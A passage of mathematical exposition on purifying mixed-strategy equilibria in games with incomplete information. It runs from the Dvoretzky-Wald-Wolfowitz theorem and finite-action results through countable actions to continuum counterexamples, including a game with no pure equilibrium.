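A single cutoff can't achieve this. The game is zero-sum and either player can guarantee herself an expected payoff of 0 by tossing a fair coin, so both earn 0 in every equilibrium. If player 1's probability of heads differed from 1/2 in either state, all types of player 2 except at most one would face uneven odds, and player 2 could earn more than 0. Player 1 must therefore play heads half the time in both states. A single cutoff $c$ would have to satisfy $c=1/2$ for the flat state and $c^2=1/2$ for the rising one, which is impossible, so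 any pure equilibrium strategy for player 1 must switch between heads and tails at least twice.

### The general construction

For other games we need the 1951 theorem, which Khan and colleagues first put into a form that suits one player. Drop the player index, and let $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ be atomless probability measures on the player's types and $g$ her behavioral strategy. Choose any finite list of test functions $v_1,\dots,v_\ell$, which are integrable functions of her action and her type. Then there is a pure strategy $g^*$ with these properties for every $\mu_k$:

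1. For every test function $v_j$, $\int_T\sum_a v_j(a,t)\,g(t;a)\,d\mu_k=\int_T v_j(g^*(t),t)\,d\mu_k$.
2. Every action has the same probability under $g^*$ as under $g$.
3. At $\mu_k$-almost every type $t$, $g$ gives positive probability to the action $g^*(t)$.

In a game, the test functions are expected payoffs, so property 1 preserves payoffs. Property 2 preserves the distribution of actions, and property 3 is the support condition.

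Property 1 follows by the same argument used to remove randomization from statistical decisions, with test functions in place of losses. Each combination of an action, a test function and a measure $\mu_k$ gives one atomless measure, and the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem gives a pure strategy that matches the randomized strategy's integrals for all these measures at once.

Property 2 follows if, for each action $b$, we add to the list the test function that equals 1 when the player takes $b$ and 0 otherwise. Its integral is the probability of $b$, so preserving the integral preserves the probability. Hosoya and Yu describe the same device in terms of payoffs. They add fictitious players whose payoffs depend only on whether a player takes a given action, so payoff equivalence for the enlarged game includes distribution equivalence for the original one. They point out that this requires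 finitely many actions, since an infinite action set would need infinitely many fictitious payoffs.

Property 3 takes one more test function, which Khan and colleagues call an additional trick. Let

$$w(a,t)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } g(t;a)=0,\\0&\text{if } g(t;a)>0.\end{cases}$$

The function $w$ equals 1 whenever the player takes an action that her original strategy rules out at her type. This never happens under $g$, so the integral of $w$ is 0 under $g$ and must also be 0 under $g^*$. Since $w$ is never negative, the types at which $g^*$ picks a forbidden action have probability 0. In the earlier example of a player who tosses a coin when her type is below 1/2 and always takes action 1 above it, the integral of $w$ is 1/4 under the rejected substitute "action 1 when $t<3/4$".

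The support condition is useful when some actions are unavailable to some types, as when a bidder cannot bid more than her budget. If the randomized strategy never uses an unavailable action, neither does its pure substitute, except perhaps on a null set of types, where we can redefine the pure strategy. Greinecker and Podczeck use a test function of this kind to respect type-dependent constraints in a more general setting.

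Khan and colleagues use this corollary to prove that every behavioral profile $g$ in the game has a strong purification, whether or not $g$ is an equilibrium. For each player $i$, they compute the payoffs $v_{ik}$ from the other players' strategies in $g$. They then apply the corollary to $g_i$, with the measures $\mu_{i1},\dots,\mu_{im}$ and the test functions $v_{i1},\dots,v_{im}$, to get a pure strategy $g_i^*$. The order of the players does not matter, because every step uses the original profile $g$.

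What remains is to check the payoffs when everybody has switched. Property 2 says that each opponent's frequencies $\gamma_{jk}$ are what they were, so the functions $v_{ik}$ have not changed. Hence, for any strategy $g_i'$ of player $i$,

$$U_i(g_i',g^*_{-i})=\sum_{k=1}^m\pi_k\int_{T_i}\sum_{a_i}v_{ik}(a_i,t_i)\,g_i'(t_i;a_i)\,\mu_{ik}(dt_i)=U_i(g_i',g_{-i}).$$

This is the deviation condition in the definition of strong payoff equivalence. Choosing $g_i'=g_i^*$ gives $U_i(g^*)=U_i(g_i^*,g_{-i})$, which equals $U_i(g)$ by property 1. Properties 2 and 3 are the other requirements of a strong purification.

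In the two-state penny game, each player has five functions: two payoff functions, two indicators and one support function. With two actions and two measures, the proof therefore uses the 1951 theorem to match integrals for twenty measures, although a single interval found by hand was enough. Many of these requirements are redundant, but the proof only needs their number to be finite.

A slightly longer list gives a stronger conclusion. Writing out $v_{ik}$ in the formula for the expected payoff gives

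$$U_i(g)=\sum_{k=1}^m\pi_k\sum_a\Big(\int_{T_i}u_i(a,k,t_i)\,g_i(t_i;a_i)\,\mu_{ik}(dt_i)\Big)\prod_{j\ne i}\gamma_{jk}(a_j),$$

where $a$ runs over the finitely many action profiles. Player $i$'s strategy enters this formula, and the corresponding formulas for the other players, only through finitely many integrals. If we take as test functions her payoffs against each combination of opposing actions in each state, her pure strategy reproduces all of these integrals. The substitution then changes nobody's expected payoff, whatever strategies the others use. That is exact equivalence in the sense of Hosoya and Yu.

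Purification with finite actions does not require a player's type to contain a component that is irrelevant to payoffs. The types in the penny games were pure noise, but the theorem also applies when a firm's type is its production cost, which affects its profit from every action. Greinecker and Podczeck do extract a payoff-irrelevant component from the players' information to randomize with in their own proofs, but they stress that the classical finite-action results do not directly depend on one.

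### What the papers of 1982 and 1985 proved

Two earlier papers had already obtained pure equilibria under assumptions like these. In the model of *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, by Radner and Rosenthal, there is no common state and each player's observation is independent of the others'. A player need not know her own payoffs, which depend on a further variable about which her observation may be informative. For example, two oil companies might each have a survey of their own tract. A company's survey may be informative about the value of its own tract, but it must be independent of the rival's survey and tract value taken together. The values of the two tracts may still be correlated, for instance because both depend on an oil price about which neither survey is informative.

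Radner and Rosenthal proved in 1982 that every equilibrium of such a game has a payoff-equivalent pure equilibrium. They noted in a footnote that their method resembled the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, but they did not base a proof on it. Khan and colleagues do so by replacing the unknown payoff with its conditional expectation given the player's observation. The company with the survey $t_i$ treats its profit from each action as the average over all tract values consistent with $t_i$, weighted by their probabilities. The resulting game has private values, independent types and a single state, and every profile has the same expected payoffs as in the original game. The general theorem then gives every behavioral profile a strong purification, whereas the 1982 theorem applies only to equilibria and guarantees only payoff equivalence.

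The finite common state comes from Milgrom and Weber. In *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information* they proved that a pure equilibrium exists when types are atomless and independent given the state, there are finitely many actions, and each player's payoff depends only on the actions, the state and that player's own type. They also asserted that any profile, even one that is not an equilibrium, has a pure counterpart that meets the support condition and has the same action distributions in each state. This is true, but, as mentioned earlier, they wrongly credited it to the 1951 article on statistical decisions.

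That article covers properties 1 and 2 of the corollary, but property 3 needs the extra test function $w$. The gap is easy to miss because the 1951 article lists four equations as consequences of its earlier results, and one of them can't be derived as described there. Khan and colleagues thank Zhixiang Zhang for this observation.

The mistaken credit does not affect the existence of pure equilibria. At almost every type, an equilibrium strategy mixes only among actions that are optimal for that type, given what it reveals about the state. A pure substitute that preserves the opponents' frequencies and the player's own expected payoff must also choose an optimal action at almost every type, because a loss on an event of positive probability could not be made up elsewhere. Properties 1 and 2, which the 1951 article does prove, are therefore enough to obtain pure equilibria.

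Later finite-action theorems relax the assumptions on types and payoffs. In *Purification of Bayes Nash equilibrium with correlated types and interdependent payoffs*, Barelli and Duggan (2015) allow types to be correlated, payoffs to be interdependent, and the set of feasible actions to depend on type. They apply their results to auctions and voting.

### From an equilibrium in randomized strategies to a pure one

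Purification starts from an equilibrium, whose existence follows fairly easily from the last formula for $U_i(g)$ under the present assumptions. The set of behavioral strategies is convex and compact in the weak-star topology from the extreme-point proof. The integrals in the formula are continuous in the strategies under this topology, and so are the expected payoffs, which are finite sums of products of these integrals. Each player's payoff is also linear in her own strategy, so her set of best responses is convex. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the others.

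Milgrom and Weber's own existence theorem is more general. According to He and colleagues, it assumes continuous payoffs and the density condition, which means that the joint distribution of types has a density with respect to the product of its marginals. Balder later improved the theorem and stated it for behavioral strategies in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*. When actions are finite in number, continuity in actions is automatic. Conditional independence with finitely many states implies the density condition. In the two-state penny game, for example, the density is

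$$q(t_1,t_2)=\frac{2(1+4t_1t_2)}{(1+2t_1)(1+2t_2)} .$$

It exceeds 1 when both types are high or both are low, which reflects the positive correlation that the state creates.

The behavioral equilibrium has a strong purification, which is also an equilibrium because the two are strongly payoff equivalent. So a pure equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many players and actions, private values, and atomless types that are independent conditional on a state that takes finitely many values.

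The two-step route reveals little about what the pure equilibrium looks like. Athey (2001) calls it limited and does not use purification. As He and colleagues describe it, Athey assumed a single-crossing property, roughly that higher types have more to gain from higher actions, and proved that a monotone pure equilibrium exists, in which higher types never take lower actions. For an economist studying auctions, a bid that rises with the bidder's valuation is a more believable prediction than an arbitrary measurable rule. But purification also covers games with no monotone equilibrium, such as the two-state penny game, since a monotone strategy with two actions has at most one cutoff.

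### Games with a continuum of players

Khan and colleagues also apply the corollary to large games, in which the players form an atomless probability space and each player's payoff depends on her own action and the overall distribution of actions. Here the players take the place of the types. Suppose a continuum of drivers choose between two roads, and every driver is indifferent when half of them take each road. If they all toss coins, the corollary provides a fixed assignment of drivers to roads with the same overall split and the same average payoff. More generally, in a randomized equilibrium almost every player gets the highest payoff available to her given the distribution of actions. The assignment keeps that distribution, so it can keep the same average payoff only if almost every player still gets her highest payoff. The assignment is therefore a pure equilibrium. A related result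 covers large games that specify only the distribution of payoff functions among the players. If this distribution is atomless, every equilibrium can be replaced by one with the same distribution of actions in which players with the same payoff function take the same action.

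## How much of the theorem survives with infinitely many actions?

With finitely many actions, we could use one finite list of test functions to preserve both a player's expected payoffs and, through one indicator per action, the frequency of each action. A bid, a price or a statistical estimate can take infinitely many values, so preserving every frequency this way would need an infinite list. A pure strategy can still match any finite list of expected payoffs, whatever the set of actions. It can also match the whole distribution of actions if the actions are countable, meaning that we can number them $a_1,a_2,\dots$, but not always if they form a continuum.

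In statistics, as Dai and Feinberg explain, two decision rules are "equivalent" if they have the same finite list of expected losses. They are "strongly equivalent" if every measurable set of actions has the same probability under both rules, for each of the given measures. Strong equivalence concerns distributions of actions and differs from strong payoff equivalence in game theory.

### Matching a finite list of payoffs

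Suppose a statistician has to estimate a parameter between 0 and 1, so her action is a number $a$ in $[0,1]$. The parameter is either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. Her observation $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, with uniform density if the parameter is $\theta_1$ and density $2x$ if it is $\theta_2$. Her loss is the squared error $(a-\theta_k)^2$. If she ignores the observation and draws her estimate uniformly from $[0,1]$, the estimate has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so her risk is $\tfrac1{12}+(\tfrac12-\theta_k)^2$.

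Under squared error only the mean and variance of the estimate matter, so she could equally well toss a fair coin to choose between the estimates $\tfrac12\pm\tfrac1{\sqrt{12}}$, or about 0.21 and 0.79. She can replace the coin with the observation, reporting 0.21 when $x$ lies in $[1/4,3/4]$ and 0.79 otherwise. The interval has probability 1/2 under both distributions, so this deterministic rule has the same risk as the original under each.

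Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2005), in *On Dvoretzky--Wald--Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions*, proved that such a rule exists for finitely many atomless distributions. The losses can be any measurable functions, and the decisions can form any Borel set, which includes intervals, Euclidean spaces and nearly every set that comes up in practice. *Elimination of randomization in statistical decision theory reconsidered* had already allowed noncompact decision spaces, using an existence result for an allocation problem in economics, but it established only essential completeness, which doesn't guarantee a rule with exactly the same risks.

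A short proof is due to Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*. It reduces the problem to finitely many actions, and for bounded payoffs it runs as follows. Let $v(a,t)=(v_1(a,t),\dots,v_\ell(a,t))$ list the payoffs from action $a$ at type $t$. Under the behavioral strategy $g$, the expected payoff vector at type $t$ is

$$V(t)=\int_A v(a,t)\,g(t;da).$$

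This vector is an average of attainable vectors, meaning vectors $v(a,t)$ for single actions $a$. It therefore lies in their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many of them, even if the set of attainable vectors is not closed. Suppose $V(t)$ were outside the hull. Then some hyperplane through $V(t)$ would have all the attainable vectors on it or on one side of it. Since their average $V(t)$ lies on the hyperplane, almost all of them must lie on it too. We could then repeat the argument inside the hyperplane, one dimension lower each time, until almost all of them equaled $V(t)$. But then $V(t)$ would be attainable and therefore in the hull, which is a contradiction.

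Carathéodory's theorem states that in $\ell$ dimensions every point of a convex hull is a weighted average of at most $\ell+1$ points of the original set. So there are actions $x_r(t)$ and weights $\lambda_r(t)$ with

$$V(t)=\sum_{r=1}^{\ell+1}\lambda_r(t)\,v(x_r(t),t).$$

A measurable selection theorem guarantees that we can choose the actions and weights as measurable functions of $t$.

Now treat $r=1,\dots,\ell+1$ as labels. Label $r$ is an instruction to take action $x_r(t)$, which may be a different action at every type. There may be a continuum of actions, but there are only $\ell+1$ labels, and drawing label $r$ with probability $\lambda_r(t)$ is a behavioral strategy with finitely many actions. The 1951 theorem replaces it with a partition of the types into events $S_1,\dots,S_{\ell+1}$ that preserves the integrals of all the functions $v_j(x_r(t),t)$. The pure strategy $g^*$ takes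 action $x_r(t)$ when $t$ is in $S_r$, and

$$\int_T v_j(g^*(t),t)\,d\mu_k=\sum_{r=1}^{\ell+1}\int_T\lambda_r(t)\,v_j(x_r(t),t)\,d\mu_k=\int_T V_j(t)\,d\mu_k$$

for every payoff $v_j$ and every measure $\mu_k$.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak also let the set of available actions vary with the type. If we take the available actions at $t$ to be the support of $g(t)$, the pure strategy meets the support condition. Their proof works on any complete atomless probability space of types. They say that the proof by Feinberg and Piunovskiy relies on a long, complicated earlier theorem and on a Borel structure on the types.

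The guarantee covers only the payoffs on the list. In the estimation problem, the randomized rule can produce any estimate between 0 and 1, while the deterministic rule produces only two. With absolute error as the loss and a parameter of 1/2, the expected loss is 0.25 under the randomized rule and about 0.29 under the deterministic one. The theorem can also cover the absolute error if it is added to the list, but the resulting deterministic rule may be different.

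### Infinitely many measures at once

The theorem Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove is about conditional expectations, and it can handle infinitely many measures. Earlier we saw that if a player of type $t$ takes action 1 with probability $t$, no pure strategy matches her integrals under all the densities $1,2t,3t^2,\dots$. Suppose instead that her type is a pair $(s,z)$, uniform on the unit square, and that she takes action 1 with probability $s$. Under the pure strategy "action 1 if $z<s$", the conditional probability of action 1 given $s$ is also $s$. This strategy therefore matches the original under every density that depends on $s$ alone, and there is a continuum of these.

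Let $\mathcal G$ be a sigma-algebra contained in the player's own, such as the events that depend only on $s$. A $\mathcal G$-atom is an event $D$ of positive probability such that every event the player can observe agrees within $D$, up to a null set, with some event in $\mathcal G$. If there are no $\mathcal G$-atoms, then for every behavioral strategy and every finite list of payoffs there is a pure strategy with the same conditional expected payoffs given $\mathcal G$. The square has none, because $z$ is still uniform once $s$ is known. If $\mathcal G$ contains only events of probability 0 and 1, a $\mathcal G$-atom is an ordinary atom, and the result reduces to the unconditional one. The proof uses the same labels as before but replaces Lyapunov's theorem with a conditional version that Dynkin and Evstigneev published in 1976.

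Jaśkiewicz and Nowak apply this to a decision maker who faces a hostile nature. Nature picks a parameter, possibly from an infinite set, that affects the distribution of the type. The decision maker wants the highest worst-case expected payoff, subject to limits on her worst-case expected costs. In one example, a firm observes its capital stock and a shock before it chooses a production plan. Nature's choice affects the distribution of the capital stock, while the shock is atomless and independent of it. The problem has a randomized solution under standard compactness conditions if some randomized plan satisfies the limits. With $\mathcal G$ as the events determined by the capital stock, the theorem turns this solution into a pure one with the same expected payoff and costs under every parameter. The 1951 theorem would cover only finitely many parameters.

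### Decisions over many stages

Payoff matching also extends to Markov decision processes, in which a decision maker observes a state, acts, collects rewards and moves to a new state whose distribution depends on the old state and the action. Changing her action at some states changes how often she visits others, so the measures under which payoffs must match depend on her strategy. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2019) gives an exact result for discounted processes with finitely many bounded reward functions. If the initial distribution and all transitions are atomless, every policy has a deterministic substitute with the same expected total for each reward. The substitute uses the same rule from states to actions at every stage, whereas Feinberg and Piunovskiy's earlier results allowed the rule to change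 between stages.

Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, extended this to general measurable state spaces and dropped atomlessness. With $d$ reward functions, a policy that randomizes among at most $d+1$ actions at each state is then enough, the same number as in Carathéodory's theorem. They represent each policy by a measure that gives the expected time the process spends in each set of state-action pairs. The measures of policies that meet $d$ given reward totals form a set whose extreme points come from policies of this kind, or from deterministic policies if the process is atomless.

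### Countably many actions

To match a distribution over countably many actions, a pure strategy must reproduce the integrals of infinitely many functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$, where $f_j(t)$ is the probability of action $a_j$ at type $t$. Edwards proved that this is possible for finitely many atomless measures, with no further assumption on the types, so the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem also holds for countable partitions.

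For example, let a player take action $a_j$ with probability $2^{-j}$ at every type, and let the two measures on $[0,1]$ be the uniform measure and the measure with density $2t$. Any event symmetric about 1/2 has the same probability under both. The player can therefore take $a_1$ when the distance from $t$ to the nearer end of $[0,1]$ is at least 1/4, $a_2$ when it is between 1/8 and 1/4, $a_3$ when it is between 1/16 and 1/8, and so on. Each action $a_j$ then has probability $2^{-j}$ under both measures.

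The extreme-point argument proves the general case with two changes. Compactness is less obvious than before, because probability can escape along the list of actions. As Edwards points out, the strategies "always $a_1$", "always $a_2$", "always $a_3$" and so on converge, action by action, to the zero sequence, which is not a strategy. Edwards gets around this by placing the strategies in a different dual space, which in effect adds a limiting action at infinity. For nonnegative measures there is a shorter way. Let $C$ be the set of all sequences $h=(h_1,h_2,\dots)$ of nonnegative functions whose sum is at most 1 at every type and which satisfy

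$$\int_T h_j\,d\mu_k=\int_T f_j\,d\mu_k\qquad\text{for all } j \text{ and } k.$$

This set is convex and compact, because an inequality for the sum still holds in the limit even when an equality might not. Under the constraints, the integrals of the functions $h_j$ add up to the full measure of $T$, so the functions must sum to 1 at almost every type.

The other change is in the perturbation. Suppose an extreme point $h$ of $C$ is not pure. Then at the types where it randomizes, at least two actions have positive probability. There are only countably many pairs of actions, and a countable union of null events is null, so for some pair $a_i,a_j$, both actions have probability above some $\delta>0$ on an event of positive measure. Moving a small amount of probability between $a_i$ and $a_j$ changes only the integrals of these two actions. If the amount $\zeta(t)$ added to $a_i$ and taken from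 $a_j$ has integral zero under each of the $m$ measures, all the constraints still hold. These are the same $m$ equations as with finitely many actions, so they have a nonzero solution, which contradicts the assumption that $h$ is extreme.

Having infinitely many constraints is therefore not a problem, as long as each exchange between two actions affects only finitely many of them. This condition fails with infinitely many measures, because even one exchange then affects infinitely many integrals.

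The same proof handles bounded payoffs that depend on the type. For each payoff on a finite list, we also fix the contribution that each action makes to its integral. An exchange between $a_i$ and $a_j$ must then satisfy more equations, but still finitely many. *On strongly equivalent nonrandomized transition probabilities* (2010) shows that this combined match of a distribution and a finite list of functions always exists for finite decision sets, and gives a sufficient condition for countable ones.

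### Why a game needs the whole distribution

A statistician with a known list of losses needs only the payoffs to match. In a game, each action that an opponent might switch to adds a condition on the player's distribution of actions. For example, two bidders in an all-pay auction compete for a prize worth 1 to each of them. The higher bidder wins, and both pay their bids. Before bidding, each observes an independent, uniformly distributed number that does not affect payoffs. In one equilibrium, both draw their bids uniformly from $[0,1]$ whatever they observe. Against such a rival, a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$ and costs $b$, so every bid earns 0 on average.

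Suppose player 1 instead uses the two values from the estimation problem, bidding 0.21 when $t_1<1/2$ and 0.79 otherwise. Her bids have the same mean and variance as before. If player 2 keeps bidding uniformly, both players still have an expected payoff of 0, so the new profile is payoff equivalent to the old one. But it is not an equilibrium, because player 2 can bid slightly more than 0.21, win half of the time and earn about 0.29 on average.

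A longer list of requirements reduces player 2's gain but doesn't remove it. If each of the bids $1/n,2/n,\dots,1$ must still earn player 2 nothing, player 1 can satisfy all $n$ requirements by bidding $\tfrac1{2n},\tfrac3{2n},\dots,\tfrac{2n-1}{2n}$ with probability $1/n$ each. But player 2 can then earn almost $\tfrac1{2n}$ by bidding just above one of these values. Player 2 has nothing to gain only if, for every $b$ in $[0,1]$, player 1 bids below $b$ with probability $b$, and that condition determines the whole distribution of player 1's bid. The same can happen without a jump in payoffs at equal bids. If player 2's payoff were instead the distance $|a-b|$ between the two bids, her expected payoff as a function of $b$ would also determine the distribution of $a$.

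The construction for finite actions has to preserve both a player's own payoffs and her opponents' incentives. Preserving her own payoffs only requires matching the expected value of one function in each common state, and Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result shows that this is possible for any Borel action set. Her opponents' incentives stay the same in every possible game only if the pure strategy keeps her whole distribution of actions in each state.

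Khan and Rath (2009), in *On games with incomplete information and the Dvoretsky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem with countable partitions*, used Edwards's theorem to show that the results of Milgrom and Weber still hold for countable action sets, with no additional assumptions on the space of types. They also gave a direct elementary proof of the countable theorem. Purification still needs an equilibrium to start from, and a game with infinite action sets may not have one. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium even in randomized strategies.

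In the all-pay auction, a pure strategy can easily replace the randomized one even though the bids form a continuum, because each player can bid the number she observes, which is uniform on $[0,1]$. *On strongly equivalent nonrandomized transition probabilities* proves that if a strategy randomizes identically at every type, a pure strategy can always match its distribution of actions under finitely many atomless measures. An example by Loeb and Sun shows that when the randomization varies with the type, an exact match on a continuum can be impossible even for two measures.

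## Why does exact purification fail when actions form a continuum?

In the all-pay auction, each player could replace her random bid with the number she observed, because every type randomized in the same way. When each type randomizes over its own set of actions, a pure strategy may have to divide the unit interval of types more finely than any measurable subset can. As a result, some behavioral strategies have no exact pure substitute, and one well-behaved two-player game has no pure equilibrium.

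### No set contains half of every interval

Suppose a measurable set $S\subset[0,1]$ contained exactly half of every interval $[0,x]$. With $\mu$ for the uniform measure and $1_S$ for the indicator function of $S$, this means

$$\mu(S\cap[0,x])=\int_0^x 1_S(t)\,dt=\frac x2\qquad\text{for all } x\in[0,1].$$

The derivative of the integral is $1_S(x)$ at almost every $x$, by Lebesgue's differentiation theorem, and the derivative of $x/2$ is $1/2$. So the indicator would equal $1/2$ almost everywhere, which is impossible because it takes only the values 0 and 1.

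We can reach the same contradiction without calculus. By subtraction, $S$ would contain half of every interval $[x,y]$, and therefore half of every finite union of disjoint intervals. Such unions approximate any measurable set as closely as we like, so $S$ would contain half of every measurable set, including itself. Then $\mu(S)=\mu(S)/2$, so $\mu(S)=0$, but setting $x=1$ gives $\mu(S)=1/2$. In probabilistic terms, $S$ would be independent of every event, including itself, which is possible only if its probability is 0 or 1, not 1/2.

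Any finite number of these requirements can be met together, but the full continuum of them cannot. The set of numbers in $[0,x]$ whose $r$-th binary digit is 0 has measure exactly $x/2$ when $x$ is a multiple of $2^{-(r-1)}$, and its measure differs from $x/2$ by at most $2^{-(r+1)}$ for every other $x$.

Exact purification also fails for shares other than one half, including shares that vary with $t$. If $p$ is a function with values strictly between 0 and 1, no set $S$ satisfies $\mu(S\cap[0,x])=\int_0^x p(t)\,dt$ for every $x$, because then $1_S$ would equal $p$ almost everywhere. For $p(t)=t$, this is the same obstacle as in the earlier example, where a pure strategy had to match the integrals of $p$ under all the densities $1,2t,3t^2,\dots$ at once.

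### Playing $t$ or $-t$

Consider a single player whose type $t$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and whose action $a$ can be any number in $[-1,1]$. Her payoff is

$$u(a,t)=-\big|\,|a|-t\,\big|,$$

so she loses the distance between the size of her action and her type, and the sign of the action doesn't matter. Let $g$ be the behavioral strategy that plays $t$ or $-t$ with probability 1/2 each. It earns 0, the highest possible payoff. The size of her action is uniform on $[0,1]$ and its sign is an independent fair coin, so the action itself is uniform on $[-1,1]$.

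Suppose a pure strategy $f$ has the same expected payoff and the same distribution of actions as $g$. Since the payoff is never positive, $f$ can earn 0 on average only if $|f(t)|=t$ at almost every type. Let $S$ be the set of types at which $f(t)=t$. Then $f$ picks an action in $[0,x]$ when $t$ is in $S$ and $t\le x$, which happens with probability $\mu(S\cap[0,x])$. Because the actions must be uniformly distributed on $[-1,1]$, this probability must be $x/2$ for every $x$, but no measurable set $S$ has this property. The support condition leads to the same contradiction without using payoffs, because it also forces $f(t)$ to be $t$ or $-t$, the only actions to which $g$ gives positive probability at type $t$.

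Each requirement is easy to meet alone. The rule $f(t)=t$ gives a payoff of 0 but never produces a negative action, while $f(t)=2t-1$ makes the action uniform on $[-1,1]$ but gives an average payoff of $-1/3$. A better rule divides $[0,1]$ into $n$ equal intervals. It stretches the lower half of each interval over the whole interval, and does the same with the upper half but reverses the sign. The action is then uniform, and the average loss is $1/(4n)$. The player can bring this loss as close to zero as she likes by increasing $n$, but she can't eliminate it while keeping the action uniform. Hosoya and Yu prove that approximate substitutes exist in a much wider class of games.

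The extreme-point proof for countably many actions fails here because it needs two actions that both have positive probability on an event of positive measure, so that it can move a little probability back and forth between them. In this game only type $t$ randomizes between $t$ and $-t$, and a single type has probability zero. If type $t$ plays $t$ with probability $p(t)$ and $-t$ otherwise, her action falls in $[0,x]$ with probability $\int_0^x p(t)\,dt$, and this equals $x/2$ for every $x$ only if $p(t)=1/2$ at almost every type. So $g$ is the only strategy that earns 0 and has a uniform distribution of actions, which makes it an extreme point of the set of such strategies even though it isn't pure.

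The example also shows that the convexity Lyapunov's theorem gives for finitely many actions can fail for a continuum. Consider the set of action distributions produced by pure strategies that choose $t$ or $-t$ at each type $t$. "Always $t$" gives the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, and "always $-t$" gives the uniform distribution on $[-1,0]$. Their average is the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]$, which none of these strategies produces, so the set isn't convex. It isn't closed either, because choosing the sign by the $r$-th binary digit of $t$ gives distributions that converge to the uniform distribution on $[-1,1]$ as $r$ grows. A fixed-point argument that used pure best responses directly would need both convexity and closedness.

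With a single measure on the types, the distribution alone was easy to match, so forcing $|f(t)|=t$ required either the payoff or the support condition. A second measure can also force this equality. Loeb and Sun (2006), in *Purification of measure-valued maps*, extended the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem from finite action sets to complete separable metric spaces, for types in a Loeb space, which is a probability space much richer than the unit interval. They also gave a counterexample showing that the extension fails, even in simple cases, without this restriction on the types.

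We can see how two measures suffice from the same strategy $g$. Let $\mu_1$ be the uniform measure and $\mu_2$ the measure with density $2t$, and suppose that a pure strategy $f$ had the same action distribution as $g$ under each. Under $\mu_1$ the action has density 1/2 on $[-1,1]$, and under $\mu_2$ it has density $|a|$. An action $a$ is thus $2|a|$ times as likely under $\mu_2$ as under $\mu_1$. For every bounded measurable function $\varphi$ of the action, this gives

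$$\int_0^1\varphi(f(t))\,2t\,dt=\int_{-1}^1\varphi(a)\,|a|\,da=\int_0^1\varphi(f(t))\,2|f(t)|\,dt .$$

Choosing $\varphi(a)=|a|$ shows that $\int t\,|f(t)|\,dt=\int f(t)^2dt$. The integral of $f(t)^2$ is 1/3, because $f$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$, and the integral of $t^2$ is also 1/3. Therefore

$$\int_0^1\big(t-|f(t)|\big)^2dt=\frac13-\frac23+\frac13=0,$$

so $|f(t)|=t$ at almost every type, and $f$ again needs a set that contains half of every interval. In a game with the two states "flat" and "rising", a player who uses $g$ therefore has no pure substitute with the same action distribution in each state, whatever the payoffs are.

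### A game with no pure equilibrium

The player in the example doesn't need to randomize, because she can play $t$ at every type without affecting anyone else. The sign of her action matters once an opponent responds to it. Khan, Rath and Sun (1999), in *On a private information game without pure strategy equilibria*, built a two-player game on this idea. Types are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, and actions lie in $[-1,1]$. Each player's payoff is continuous and depends only on the two actions and the player's own type. The game meets every hypothesis of the existence theorems for pure equilibria known at the time, except that the action set is an interval.

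The payoffs are

$$\begin{aligned}u_1(a_1,a_2,t_1)&=-\big|t_1-|a_1|\big|+(t_1-a_1)\,z(t_1,a_2),\\ u_2(a_1,a_2,t_2)&=-\big|t_2-|a_2|\big|-(t_2-a_2)\,z(t_2,a_1).\end{aligned}$$

The function $z(t,b)$ truncates the opponent's action $b$ at a level that depends on the player's own type. With $c=\min(t,\tfrac12)$,

$$z(t,b)=\begin{cases}c&\text{if } b>c,\\ b&\text{if } -c\le b\le c,\\ -c&\text{if } b<-c.\end{cases}$$

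The first term of each payoff comes from the one-player example and rewards an action whose absolute value is close to the player's type. The second term makes the signs of the actions matter. For player 1 it is zero at $a_1=t_1$ and equals $2t_1z(t_1,a_2)$ at $a_1=-t_1$, so she prefers $-t_1$ when player 2's action is positive and $t_1$ when it is negative. Player 2's second term has the opposite sign, so he wants his action to have the same sign as hers, as in matching pennies.

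Whatever the opponent does, a player's best action at type $t$ is $t$ or $-t$. A player who moves a distance $d$ away from these actions loses $d$ through the first term and gains at most $d/2$ through the second, because $z$ never exceeds 1/2 in absolute value.

Truncation makes the game difficult. If $z(t,b)$ were $b$, every type would care only about the opponent's average action. Both players could then play $t$ when their type $t$ is below $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ and $-t$ when it is above. The average action would be zero and every type would be indifferent between the two signs, so this would be a pure equilibrium. With truncation, type $t$ treats all opposing actions above $t$ alike, and all those below $-t$ alike. Each type therefore cares about a different average, and a pure strategy has to balance a continuum of averages instead of one.

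If both players randomize between $t$ and $-t$ with equal probability, their actions are distributed symmetrically around zero. The expected value of $z$ is then zero for every type, so every type is indifferent between $t$ and $-t$. The players are therefore in equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 0.

To see that there is no pure equilibrium, take any equilibrium, pure or not. Almost every type chooses only between $t$ and $-t$. Let $e_i(t)$ be the probability that type $t$ of player $i$ plays $t$, minus the probability that she plays $-t$. A fair coin gives $e_i(t)=0$, while a pure strategy gives $1$ or $-1$ at almost every type. When an opponent of type $s$ plays $\pm s$, the function $z(t,\cdot)$ takes the value $\pm\min(s,t,\tfrac12)$. The expected value of $z$ for someone of type $t$ who faces player $i$ is therefore

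$$w_i(t)=\int_0^1\min(s,t,\tfrac12)\,e_i(s)\,ds .$$

Suppose player 1 plays $t$ at types below 1/2 and $-t$ at types above, a rule that adequately replaced a coin flip in matching pennies with uniform types. Then $w_1(t)=-t^2/2$ for $t\le1/2$ and $w_1(t)=-1/8$ for larger types. Every type of player 2 except zero strictly prefers a negative action, and player 1 then wants to play $t$ at every type. Player 2 responds by playing $t$ as well. Player 1 then prefers $-t$, and the best responses keep changing in this way.

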